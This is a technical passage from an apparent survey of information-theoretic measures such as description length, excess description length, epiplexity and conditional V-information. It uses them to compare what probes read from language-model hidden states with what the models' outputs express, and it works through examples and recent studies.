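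Someone still has to choose the target loss, and that choice can decide which representation needs fewer labels. In the parity example, the noisy copy reaches a target of 0.5 bits after very few labels, while the raw input needs about 100. If the target is 0.4 bits, the raw input still needs about 100 labels, but the noisy copy never reaches the target. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the target. For applications, they suggest basing the target on how accurate the system needs to be.

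Estimating surplus description length (SDL) with guaranteed accuracy also takes many labelled examples. Under the theorem in "Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors", measuring the surplus over the first 1,000 labels to within 10 bits, with 95 per cent confidence and losses capped at 1 bit, would take about 53 million labelled examples. The paper's experiments instead use repeated samples of 10 to 20 different sizes, drawn from one data set.

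Whitney and colleagues first define SDL using the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, the true conditional entropy, as the target. They say that SDL defined this way stays bounded as the data grow. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* instead defines SDL with the best loss in the model class, which for a probe is the V-entropy. This loss is often unknown, so the paper's own measure uses the trained model's test loss instead.

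Pimentel and Cotterell show that the claim of boundedness fails for an ideal Bayesian learner with continuous weights, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The classical formula for codelength gives the same result, because its term for the probe's parameters grows with log₂ n. For a probe with ten parameters, the surplus grows by 5 bits each time the number of labels doubles, which is slow enough that codelength per label still converges. Setting the target above the final loss keeps SDL finite. In the parity example, SDL is finite even with a target of zero, because only finitely many strings s are possible.

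### Information for a learner that can be misled

In place of V-information's observer, who can always find the best predictor in V, Pimentel and Cotterell use a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over predictors and updates it on a set of labelled examples D. They define Bayesian mutual information as

I_θ(X → Y | D) = H_θ(Y | D) − H_θ(Y | X, D).

Both terms are cross-entropies that measure how well the agent's current predictions do on average in the real population, the first without X and the second with X. On the loss-data curve, their difference is the distance between the agent's loss without X and its loss with X after the same number of labels.

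Bayesian mutual information can be negative. In a two-class version of Pimentel and Cotterell's example, X is a fair coin flip and Y is an unrelated label that is true half the time. The agent initially suspects that they are connected, and gives "true" a probability of 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Seeing the coin therefore raises its average surprise at the label from 1 bit to 1.085, so the coin flip carries −0.085 bits of information about the label. The observer in V-information would ignore the coin, but the agent hasn't yet learned that the coin and the label are unrelated.

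As the labels accumulate, Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information, where V contains every predictor that the prior gives positive weight. The proof uses a theorem that, under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the predictor in V with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, even if no predictor in V matches them exactly. This predictor also has the lowest cross-entropy, so the agent's losses with and without X approach the two V-entropies. If V contains the true probabilities, the limit is Shannon's mutual information.

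Pimentel and Cotterell measured how this quantity changes with training data, from a single example to a full collection of annotated sentences. They used English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, and compared BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with fastText and random word vectors. One task was to predict the type of grammatical link between words. With very little data, fastText's information was already positive, but the three BERT-type representations carried negative information, so the agent would have predicted better from the label frequencies alone.

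They attribute the negative values to overfitting, because the agent has to fit many coordinates with only a weak prior. Their approximation probably made this worse. A true Bayesian agent averages over all the predictors that remain plausible, but their probes used only the most probable one, which tends to be overconfident when there are few labels.

In English, ALBERT made the most information available once there were enough labels. On the grammatical-link task, the curves were still rising when all the labelled data had been used, so their final heights underestimate the V-information. The part-of-speech curves also differed clearly when labels were scarce, which undercuts the conclusion in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a task for comparing representations.

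### When a short code guarantees good predictions

The online code encodes every label after the first block using a probe that has not trained on that label. If the examples are a random sample, the average number of bits per label is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on new examples across all the predictors used in the code. A short code is therefore good evidence that those predictors generalise, and this argument needs no theory about the probe's weights. But the code length reflects the whole sequence of probes, and the last one could be worse than average if its training went badly.

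Yang and colleagues tried to prove a guarantee for the final network from its model cost, R. They started from the result described earlier, that the average R is an upper bound on the information in the trained weights. They then applied an existing theorem that limits how many more errors a predictor with a short description can make on test examples than on training examples.

The first step can fail when a network fits its training labels poorly, so a low R provides no guarantee for a network that has barely learned anything.

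Even when the first step holds, the bound for deterministic training is too weak to exclude any result. It covers m training examples and k test examples, split at random from one pool, and its proof adds the bits needed to specify the split. There are C = (m + k)! / (m! k!) equally likely splits, so even the worst outcome, in which the network gets every test example wrong, is assigned a probability of at least 1/C. The bound excludes only outcomes with probabilities below

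(δ / 2C) · 2^(−2E[R]/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This threshold is always smaller than 1/C, so the bound allows a test error of 100 per cent even if R is zero.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On CIFAR-10, R had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in error rates, compared with 0.72 for the best of six alternative measures. However, these correlations covered only networks with training accuracy above 85 per cent.

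Neither the online code nor R guarantees that a predictor will work on a different kind of data. In Marty and colleagues' digit experiment, colour gave the shortest description when there were few images, but networks that relied on it failed on test images where colour no longer matched the label.

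## Counting the bits that training writes into the model

The measures so far train a separate probe without changing the language model's weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's own training on new examples, often with a large gain in performance. This training may have taught the model a new ability, or it may have elicited one that the model already had but didn't show. The model can score equally poorly before training in both cases, so that score isn't enough to distinguish them. In January 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposed distinguishing them by counting how many useful bits the model absorbs from the labels.

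### Excess description length

The count uses the online code, with the language model in place of the probe. Alice and Bob both start with the model's original weights, θ₀, and update their copies after each label. They don't use the uniform code for the first labels, so anything the model can already predict shortens the message from the start. Afterwards they can train on the same examples again without sending any more bits, until they reach the final weights θ*. The excess description length (EDL) of n labels is

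EDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) − n · L_test(θ*),

where θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after i − 1 labels and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average cross-entropy on new examples.

Voita and Titov's model codelength counts the whole code as learning if the probe has memorised its training labels. EDL avoids this because memorised labels don't help on new examples.

Suppose three copies of a network, each trained differently beforehand, learn from the same 1,000 true/false labels, half of them true. All three end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label. One has that loss from the start, and the other two only guess, with a loss of 1 bit per label, until their loss suddenly drops.

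| Starting model | Labels before the drop | Codelength, bits | EDL, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already shows the ability | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Learns quickly | 20 | 216 | 16 |
| Learns slowly | 500 | 600 | 400 |

The quick and slow learners have the same loss before and after training, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 25.

The average EDL can't be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. Each label then takes, on average, at least as many bits to encode during training as it would with the final model. Overfitting can break this condition and make the EDL negative.

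Dividing the average EDL by n gives the average loss during training minus the final loss. The paper calls this an upper bound on the improvement from training, but according to the paper's equation it is a lower bound, because the total improvement also includes the drop from the starting loss to the average. For example, the quick learner improved by 0.8 bits per label, but its EDL per label is 0.016 bits.

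EDL is also at most the surplus description length measured against the best loss in the model class, since the final model can't beat that loss on average. If training approaches the best loss as the data grow, the two measures converge per label, but the difference in total bits can still grow. For example, if the gap between the final loss and the best loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the total difference grows in proportion to √n.

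EDL also depends on the training procedure. A model trained with one-tenth the learning rate may reach the same final loss more slowly, which raises its EDL. An experimenter who compares two models by EDL therefore has to train them the same way.

### Toy examples

In the first of the paper's five simple cases, the labels are random. With k possible labels, each takes log₂ k bits to send, and encoding a new label with the final model takes at least as many. EDL is therefore about zero, even if the model memorises the training set.

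The second case illustrates the paper's account of elicitation. Suppose the model could apply any of 1,024 equally likely rules, and the labels only have to identify the right one. That takes 10 bits, after which the model can predict every future label.

The paper also claims that one binary label can be expected to supply all 10 bits. This is wrong, because the mutual information between a label and the rule can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit. A single label can eliminate 1,023 rules only if all of them predicted the other answer. The label then had a probability of 1 in 1,024, and sending it took 10 bits. The account of elicitation still holds, since 10 bits is very little information.

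Rare skills barely affect the count. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1 per cent of cases lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, however important those cases are.

For teaching, the paper imagines a task made up of K unrelated facts. Each example concerns one fact chosen at random, and seeing a fact once saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. Then

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 facts worth 1 bit each, EDL is about 5 bits after 100 examples, 534 bits after 1,790 and almost 1,000 bits after 10,000. A small EDL can therefore mean that the model has barely begun to learn. EDL per example rises at first, peaks at about 0.3 bits near 1,790 examples and then falls.

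The last case concerns format. If the correct output is "The answer is 12", the first bits a model learns may come from the wording rather than the arithmetic. The paper recommends scoring only the answer, which here is "12".

### Eliciting or teaching

According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, elicitation has a small excess description length (EDL) relative to the improvement, and its EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. Teaching has a large EDL relative to the improvement, and its EDL per example may rise before it falls.

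The second sign depends on the size of the smallest training set measured. In the table's example, EDL per label also rises for the quick learner, but only up to the twentieth label. An experimenter who started with 50 labels would only see it fall.

The paper also previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two patterns appeared across models and tasks, and shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero. In the most informative experiment, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand changed a task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

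*Bits That Count*, which uses EDL to study the same distinction, found that a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits.

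### Could the task simply be easy?

A task may also need few bits because it is easy to learn from scratch. Suppose every false statement in a data set contains the word "not". A model with no knowledge of the subject could learn this rule from a few labels and improve greatly. The ratio of EDL to improvement wouldn't distinguish this kind of learning from elicitation.

EDL has no term for the difficulty of the task. The multiplication experiment gets around this by keeping the task fixed and changing the model's earlier training. If the task had been easy, the model without the extra training would also have learned it from few bits. A small EDL is therefore much better evidence of a latent ability when a comparable model without the relevant training has a large one.

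Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, build difficulty into the definition. They write C(T) for the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T, and C(T|θ) for the shortest one that may also use a model's weights θ. The information the model contains about the task is

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ).

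For the "not" rule, C(T) is tiny, so the difference can't be large. For school mathematics, C(T) is presumably enormous. But no algorithm can compute these lengths in general, and even a good estimate of C(T) requires a short program that solves the task without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure only upper bounds on C(T|θ), not I(T; θ) itself.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. They also adapted versions of the smaller Olmo3-7B with random weights. The best of these scored 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent from the pretrained weights, so the task was not easy for an untrained network.

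### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

EDL describes what one model absorbs from one set of labels. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a data set contains for any learner with limited computing time. They consider all programs that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible data set and generate samples with those probabilities. From these they choose the program P* that gives the shortest two-part code for the data X:

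P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The two parts of the shortest code have separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)].

Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable. A million random bits have a time-bounded entropy of about a million but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either.

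A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long string that no feasible program can distinguish from random bits. If it stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Its epiplexity is small because a learner with limited time finds no structure in it.

To apply the definition to neural networks, researchers need a short program that produces the trained network. The program could contain all the finished weights, which would make it very long, or it could rebuild them by repeating the training, which takes more of the permitted time. Finzi and colleagues use the second approach. Their simpler estimate takes the network's loss on each training item when the item first appears in training, subtracts the loss at the end, and adds up the differences. This is the area between the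 training curve and its final level, so it is very similar to EDL. The estimate is a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be a bound.

A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. Alice sends the generated data to Bob, who has a copy of the student. Each item takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so she uses bits only for what the student can't yet predict. The total number of bits is the length of an explicit code for the trained student. *Requential Coding* (2026) puts the computation at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training, because both networks train and the teacher also generates data. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods often rank data sets similarly. Both take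 too much computation to guide training directly from one batch to the next, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out.

One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a starting row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. The starting row determines the result, so the Shannon conditional entropy is zero for all three rules.

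| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Close to the maximum | Close to zero |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30 and kept improving on rule 54.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, a network that predicted the final row directly probably had to learn about the patterns that move along the row and collide. A second network could work out the intermediate rows first. Its epiplexity fell abruptly above a certain amount of computation, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. High epiplexity can therefore reflect the shortcuts a learner needs when it doesn't have enough computing power to apply the simple rule that way.

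### How the amount of data determines what is worth encoding

The two-part code also lets Marty and colleagues calculate when a network should switch from a simple clue to a complicated one. If a predictor takes L bits to describe and leaves h bits of uncertainty per label, the expected total for N labels is L + Nh. A complicated predictor (2) beats a simple one (1) when

N > (L₂ − L₁) / (h₁ − h₂).

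Suppose a crude clue takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while an accurate rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.1. The accurate rule gives a shorter code only after 480 / 0.4 = 1,200 labels. At that point, the structure in the best description rises from 20 bits to 500. This is one reason epiplexity usually grows with the size of the data set.

In experiments with handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues estimated L for each clue by scrambling all the other clues, training a network on what remained, and measuring the area between the training curve and its final level, as before. When the digit's colour was a less reliable clue, networks switched from colour to shape with fewer images. Adding more watermarks to memorise delayed the switch from shape to watermarks.

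They also suggest that pretraining lowers L, because a pretrained network already contains some of the structure it needs. If earlier training cut the description of the accurate rule from 500 bits to 60, the switch would come after 100 labels instead of 1,200. Elicitation would then be the case where earlier training has supplied most of the description. The experiments didn't test this explanation, because all the networks started from random weights. The theory also assumes that a predictor uses one clue at a time, but a real network can combine several.

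### How these measures differ from V-information

V-information depends only on two levels of loss, whereas EDL is the area between the loss curve and its final level, so it also depends on how the loss fell during training. Suppose V contains every network that fine-tuning could produce from any starting weights, and none of them can get below a loss of 0.2 bits per label. The statements then carry 0.8 bits of V-information about their labels, whichever of the three models the experimenter starts with. But the EDLs from fine-tuning those models on 1,000 labels are 0, 16 and 400 bits.

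An EDL of zero can therefore mean that the model already shows the ability, that it has learned nothing, or that there is nothing to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* warns that EDL does not capture "knowledge" in any philosophical sense, because it doesn't distinguish understanding from memorisation or other ways of predicting the labels.

Time-bounded entropy is more like V-entropy, since both measure the uncertainty left to a limited observer. But V-entropy uses the most accurate predictor in V, however long its description. Time-bounded entropy uses the program that gives the shortest total code, which may be less accurate than a longer program that also runs within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues add that limits on V usually restrict the time needed to use a predictor but not the time needed to find it.

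Epiplexity is the length of the predictor itself, which has no counterpart in V-information. Its conditional version, S_T(Y|X), is the length of the best program for predicting Y from X. If X were a set of hidden states and Y their true/false labels, this length would resemble the part of the codelength that describes the probe in description-length probing.

Neither EDL nor epiplexity identifies what the learned structure is about. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board placed either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good as the others at finding the best move in a puzzle.

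These measures are therefore evidence about whether a model knows X only when the data are about X. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on true and false statements about the capitals of 50 countries and tests it on 100 others. The training labels can't teach the model the capitals of the other countries. If it absorbs only a few bits and then labels the test statements correctly, either it learned those capitals in earlier training or the statements contain another clue. For example, the false statements might name less famous cities, which the experimenter could avoid by using famous non-capitals such as Sydney. Even without such clues, the result describes the whole model after fine-tuning has changed its weights, and doesn't measure how many bits any hidden state of the original model carried.

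## Putting hidden states and outputs on one scale

A high V-information score for a hidden state doesn't show that the model's output leaves anything out, because the output may contain the same information. To find out, we have to measure what the hidden state adds for an observer who already has the output.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues extended V-information to observers who already have some other data, called a baseline, B. The conditional V-information from a representation R to the target Y is

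I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R).

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy the observer can reach with the baseline alone, and the second is the lowest it can reach with both. To estimate them, an experimenter trains two probes of the same design. The first receives B with zeros in place of R, and the second receives B and R side by side.

The older method trains one probe on the representation R and another on the baseline B, then subtracts B's score from R's. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example where this misleads. A probe on a baseline that identifies each word correctly labels the part of speech of 75 per cent of the words in a sentence, but fails on words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A second representation encodes the part of speech only when it isn't the word's usual one, so a probe on it correctly labels just 25 per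 cent of the words. Subtraction gives −50 points, which makes the second representation look useless. But a probe trained on both labels every word correctly, so the second representation adds 25 points to the baseline's score.

With cross-entropies in place of accuracies, the definitions imply an exact relation between the two methods:

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = I_V(R → Y | B) − I_V(B → Y | R).

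Subtraction therefore gives what R adds to B minus what B adds to R. Neither amount can be negative, so the conditional value is never smaller than the difference. This result requires a stronger form of optional ignorance, in which V must let the observer ignore any one input while using the others. Linear probes allow this, but an MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights doesn't, because that layer mixes B and R before the probe can ignore either.

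Hewitt and colleagues tested the conditional measure on ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline and linear probes as V. By subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. By the relation above, the word vectors add about 0.02 bits to the first layer and 0.04 to the second. So about half of the 0.04-bit gap between the layers under subtraction came from information that the word vectors already supply and that is harder to read from the second layer. These differences are small compared with the likely errors. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional estimate was 0.17 bits and its subtracted estimate was 0.18, although by definition the conditional value can't be the lower one.

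In RoBERTa, the cross-entropy of linear probes for parts of speech fell from 0.34 bits at the word vectors to 0.12 at layer 4, then rose to 0.16 at the last layer, so the information seemed to fade towards the output. But conditioning on the word vectors showed that the part-of-speech information missing from them lasted much deeper into the network.

### The model's output as the baseline

Now let the baseline be the model's output, O. The information about Y then splits into two parts:

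expressed information: I_V(O → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|O)

unexpressed information: I_V(R → Y | O) = H_V(Y|O) − H_V(Y|O, R)

They add up to everything the observer can extract from the output and the hidden state combined. The second line is constructed from existing definitions and is not yet an established measure, though two works come close to it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, take the same step for an observer with unlimited computation:

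I(Y; R | S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|R).

R is the final hidden state, and S is the list of scores the model gives to the candidate answers. S doesn't appear in the last term because anyone who has R can compute S. If S is the model's full list of next-token probabilities, this quantity is zero because the list identifies the prompt. Restricting V avoids this problem.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses V-information to define how much a model "knows" a property as how well a linear observer can predict it from a hidden state, and how much the model "expresses" it as how well it can be predicted from the answer. But the paper measures both with AUC and takes the difference.

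Subtraction can miss a hidden state that indicates only whether the model is about to make a mistake. Suppose a model's yes/no answers are right half the time, and one coordinate of the hidden state shows whether the next answer will be right. The answer and the coordinate each carry 0 bits about the truth on their own, but together they determine it, so the hidden state adds 1 bit to the answer. Logistic regression would still find nothing, because this is the XOR problem again. To detect the missing bit, an experimenter can let V multiply the two inputs, or change the target from "the statement is true" to "the model's answer is right".

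Conditioning on the output alone can also overstate how much the hidden state adds. Hidden states encode the question, so a probe may learn from the question's wording which answer is likely. In the logic task used by *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the word overlap between a conclusion and its premises separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.76, without access to the model. Adding a representation of the question, such as vectors from an unrelated text encoder, to the baseline addresses this problem.

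The same split works for description length, as Hewitt and colleagues point out for conditioning in general. If Bob already holds the model's outputs, the unexpressed part is the number of bits Alice saves when he also holds the hidden states. With the online code, this saving can be negative, because thousands of extra coordinates may slow the probe's learning more than they help it.

### What counts as output

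The amount of unexpressed information depends heavily on which output the observer sees. Suppose a model judges whether conclusions follow from their premises, and half of them do. The software always picks the more probable of YES and NO. The model gives YES one of two probabilities:

| | P(YES) = 0.99 | P(YES) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions | 80% | 20% |
| Invalid conclusions | 20% | 80% |

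Both probabilities are above one half, so the model always answers YES. An observer who sees only the answer gets 0 bits.

An observer who takes the probabilities at face value does worse than that. The valid conclusions take 0.03 bits each on average. The invalid ones take −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits when P(YES) is 0.99 and −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits when it is 0.95, for an average of 4.79. The overall average is 2.41 bits per label. Predicting with a fair coin takes 1 bit, so the expressed information is 1 − 2.41 = −1.41 bits.

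With some labelled examples, the observer can learn that a probability of 0.99 means the conclusion is valid 80 per cent of the time, and that 0.95 means it is invalid 80 per cent of the time. After this refitting, the same probabilities leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty and provide 0.28 bits of information.

Most of this gain comes from moving the threshold. The logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO, is 4.60 in the first column and 2.94 in the second. Subtracting 3.77 from every margin centres them on zero, and the model then answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. This shift provides 0.24 bits, and multiplying the shifted margins by about 1.7 provides the rest.

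Finally, suppose a probe on the hidden states is right 95 per cent of the time for both valid and invalid conclusions. This gives 0.71 bits of usable information.

| Output available to the observer | Expressed bits | Probe minus output, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 | 0.71 |
| Probabilities at face value | −1.41 | 2.12 |
| Probabilities with the threshold moved | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Probabilities refitted | 0.28 | 0.44 |

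The difference of 2.12 bits mostly measures how overconfident the model is. It can't measure hidden knowledge, because each label has only 1 bit of entropy.

Even the last figure may not equal the unexpressed information. If the probe is the best linear probe of the final hidden state, it can use everything in the margin, and the unexpressed information is 0.44 bits. If the probe reads an earlier layer and its mistakes are independent of the output's, combining the probe with the output leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the hidden state adds 0.49 bits to the information in the output.

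*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports a model that behaved much like this one. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which had valid conclusions. Moving one threshold raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

Sampling also changes how much the output reveals. If the software in the worked example sampled answers from the model's probabilities, one answer would carry only about 0.004 bits. But an observer who drew 100 answers to the same question would see about one NO when P(YES) is 0.99 and about five when it is 0.95, and could partly distinguish the two cases.

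Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared several kinds of output directly. They asked models that process images to say in one word whether a picture contained a particular object. They trained linear probes to predict the object's colour and size from the scores for the first word of the reply. The table shows the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each colour or size counts equally.

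| Data available to the probe | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% | 50% |
| Two scores, for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% |
| Scores for all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% |
| The 30 to 40 highest-scoring tokens | 84% | 73% |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% |

Almost all the information about colour looks hidden if we consider only the two main scores, but almost none does if we consider a few dozen. This is partly because many of the questions named the colour, and the probes did better on attributes mentioned in the question. Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 scores, and with that limit the accuracy for colour was 37 to 48 per cent.

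Open-ended questions allow even more ways to score the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. They scored two correct and four incorrect answers, which gave eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three of the eight pairs, or two after adjusting for answer length. The model's probability of replying "True" when asked whether each answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly. A probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly. The size of the gap between probe and output therefore depends on which output score the experimenter chooses.

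If the output is free text, V has to contain predictors that can process language. A strong predictor, such as another language model, may be able to produce the answer without the text, and its success would then be little evidence that the text carries information about the answer. The experimenter can check for this by measuring how well the same predictor does from the question alone.

V-information also counts a reliably wrong output as fully informative, because the observer can learn to reverse it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a test in which models had to answer with arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO. Qwen3-4B's margin then had an AUC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly backwards. A logistic regression with a negative weight would recover nearly all the information, but a user who trusted the answers would be misled nearly every time. To measure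 what such a user could learn, V should contain only predictors whose probability for an answer never falls as the model's score for it rises. The best of these would ignore a reversed margin and extract about 0 bits.

### Whether the hidden state is always at least as informative

The final hidden state is at least as informative as the output to an unrestricted observer, because the model computes the output from it. If h is that state and u is the row of the output matrix for YES minus the row for NO, the margin is m = u · h. The answer A is YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative.

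Statisticians call each of these steps a garbling, which means that it produces a new signal from the old one and, at most, some unrelated random noise. By a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953, one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. For the final state, the margin and the answer, this gives the same order as the data-processing inequality:

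H(Y|h) ≤ H(Y|m) ≤ H(Y|A).

A restricted observer can't always compute the output from the hidden state. The ordering is guaranteed if, for every predictor f that V allows on the output, V also allows the predictor that computes the output from the hidden state and then applies f. Linear probes of the final state meet this condition for the margin m = u · h, since wm + c = (wu) · h + c is also linear in h.

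Linear probes can extract less information from a hidden state than the emitted answer provides, because the answer depends on the sign of the margin and taking a sign is not a linear operation. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be −10, −1, 1 or 10, and the answer is right 80 per cent of the time whatever the size of the margin. The answer then provides 0.28 bits. Logistic regression on the margin provides at most 0.17 bits, because it has to be far more confident at 10 than at 1, although both deserve the same confidence. If the rest of the hidden state contains nothing relevant, subtracting one figure from the other would give the hidden state 0.11 bits less than the answer computed from it. Conditional V-information can't go negative like this, since its second probe is given the answer as well as the hidden state.

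The ordering fails by a larger margin at earlier layers. Suppose an early hidden state in the XOR example holds the two coin flips, and later layers compute the answer from them. A linear probe of the early state then extracts 0 bits, while the output provides 1 bit. If a probe of an early layer scores below the output, the model may not have computed the answer by that layer.

A probe usually reads one token position, whereas the model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading only the last token at two fixed layers can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome. It also notes that in the five cases where every reader in *Steerable but Not Decodable* failed, adding a task vector to the hidden state still steered the model's output. A state can therefore influence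 the output even when every probe tried on it fails.

Written reasoning widens the difference further. Qwen3-0.6B answered 90 per cent of the logic questions correctly when it could write up to 2,048 tokens first, compared with 81 per cent for its immediate margin with the best threshold. The model computes new hidden states for every token it writes, so the final text can contain usable information that no hidden state had before the reasoning began. A fair comparison would use the hidden states at the end of the reasoning.

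An apparent violation is sometimes only an estimation error. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that assigned tasks to six entities and then asked for the task of one of them. They trained one logistic regression on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for 25 candidate tasks. Early in the model's training, on the questions it got wrong, the regression on the scores had a cross-entropy 1.81 lower than the regression on the hidden state. The scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so the best regression on the hidden state must do at least as well as the best regression on the scores.

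The error must come from how the predictors were fitted. Each task had only 20 training examples, and the test prompts were worded differently. Both predictors were close to the 4 per cent accuracy of random guessing, at 4.7 per cent for the hidden state and 2.6 per cent for the scores. The predictor trained on the hidden state probably just assigned higher probabilities to its wrong answers. Late in the model's training, the two cross-entropies were almost equal.

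### Making the comparison fair

Comparisons are most often unfair because only the probe learns from labels. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested models on causal questions set in imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on labelled questions that agree with common sense was right about 97 per cent of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right about half the time. Ding and Zhang measure the gap by subtracting the second accuracy from the first, so a badly placed threshold between yes and no would count as a failure to express knowledge. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter should also train a predictor on the model's output scores, using the same labelled examples.

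Some researchers have fine-tuned the model instead. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) points out that probes learn from many examples while the model answers without any. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were 6.9 and 4.0 points more accurate than the probe's on two of three data sets, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) found that fine-tuning or recalibration narrowed the gap on a test of word meanings but didn't close it. Unlike refitting the output scores, fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it the task, so it is the less precise remedy.

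Poor calibration makes an output look less informative than it is, as in the worked example. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote at the end of its forecasts. The two were almost equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the model was overconfident, and forecasts it rated at 93 per cent came true only 70 per cent of the time. The average log loss on these forecasts is 1.22 bits when they are scored at 93 per cent, and falls to 0.88 bits when they are scored at 70 per cent. *Cognitive Dissonance* likewise attributes most of the advantage of probes to better calibration.

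Recalibration doesn't always need labels. On the logic questions, setting the threshold at the median margin worked as well as fitting it with labels, and it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. A threshold fitted to one wording of the prompt carried over only partly to others, so experimenters should refit it for each wording.

Many studies report how often a probe is right on the questions that the model got wrong. The model's accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the comparison always favours the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the label Y be 0 or 1, and let the model's scores for the two labels be 0 and Y − 2. The second score is always lower, so the model always answers 0. A probe that reads Y from the hidden state is right on every one of the model's mistakes, but Y can be read just as accurately from the second score.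 For yes/no questions, selecting the model's mistakes also reveals the label, because the right answer is always the opposite of the model's. The remedy is to measure both the hidden states and the outputs on all the questions.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows how this selection can distort even a comparison in units of information. It uses Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate e among K equally likely answers into a minimum amount of information:

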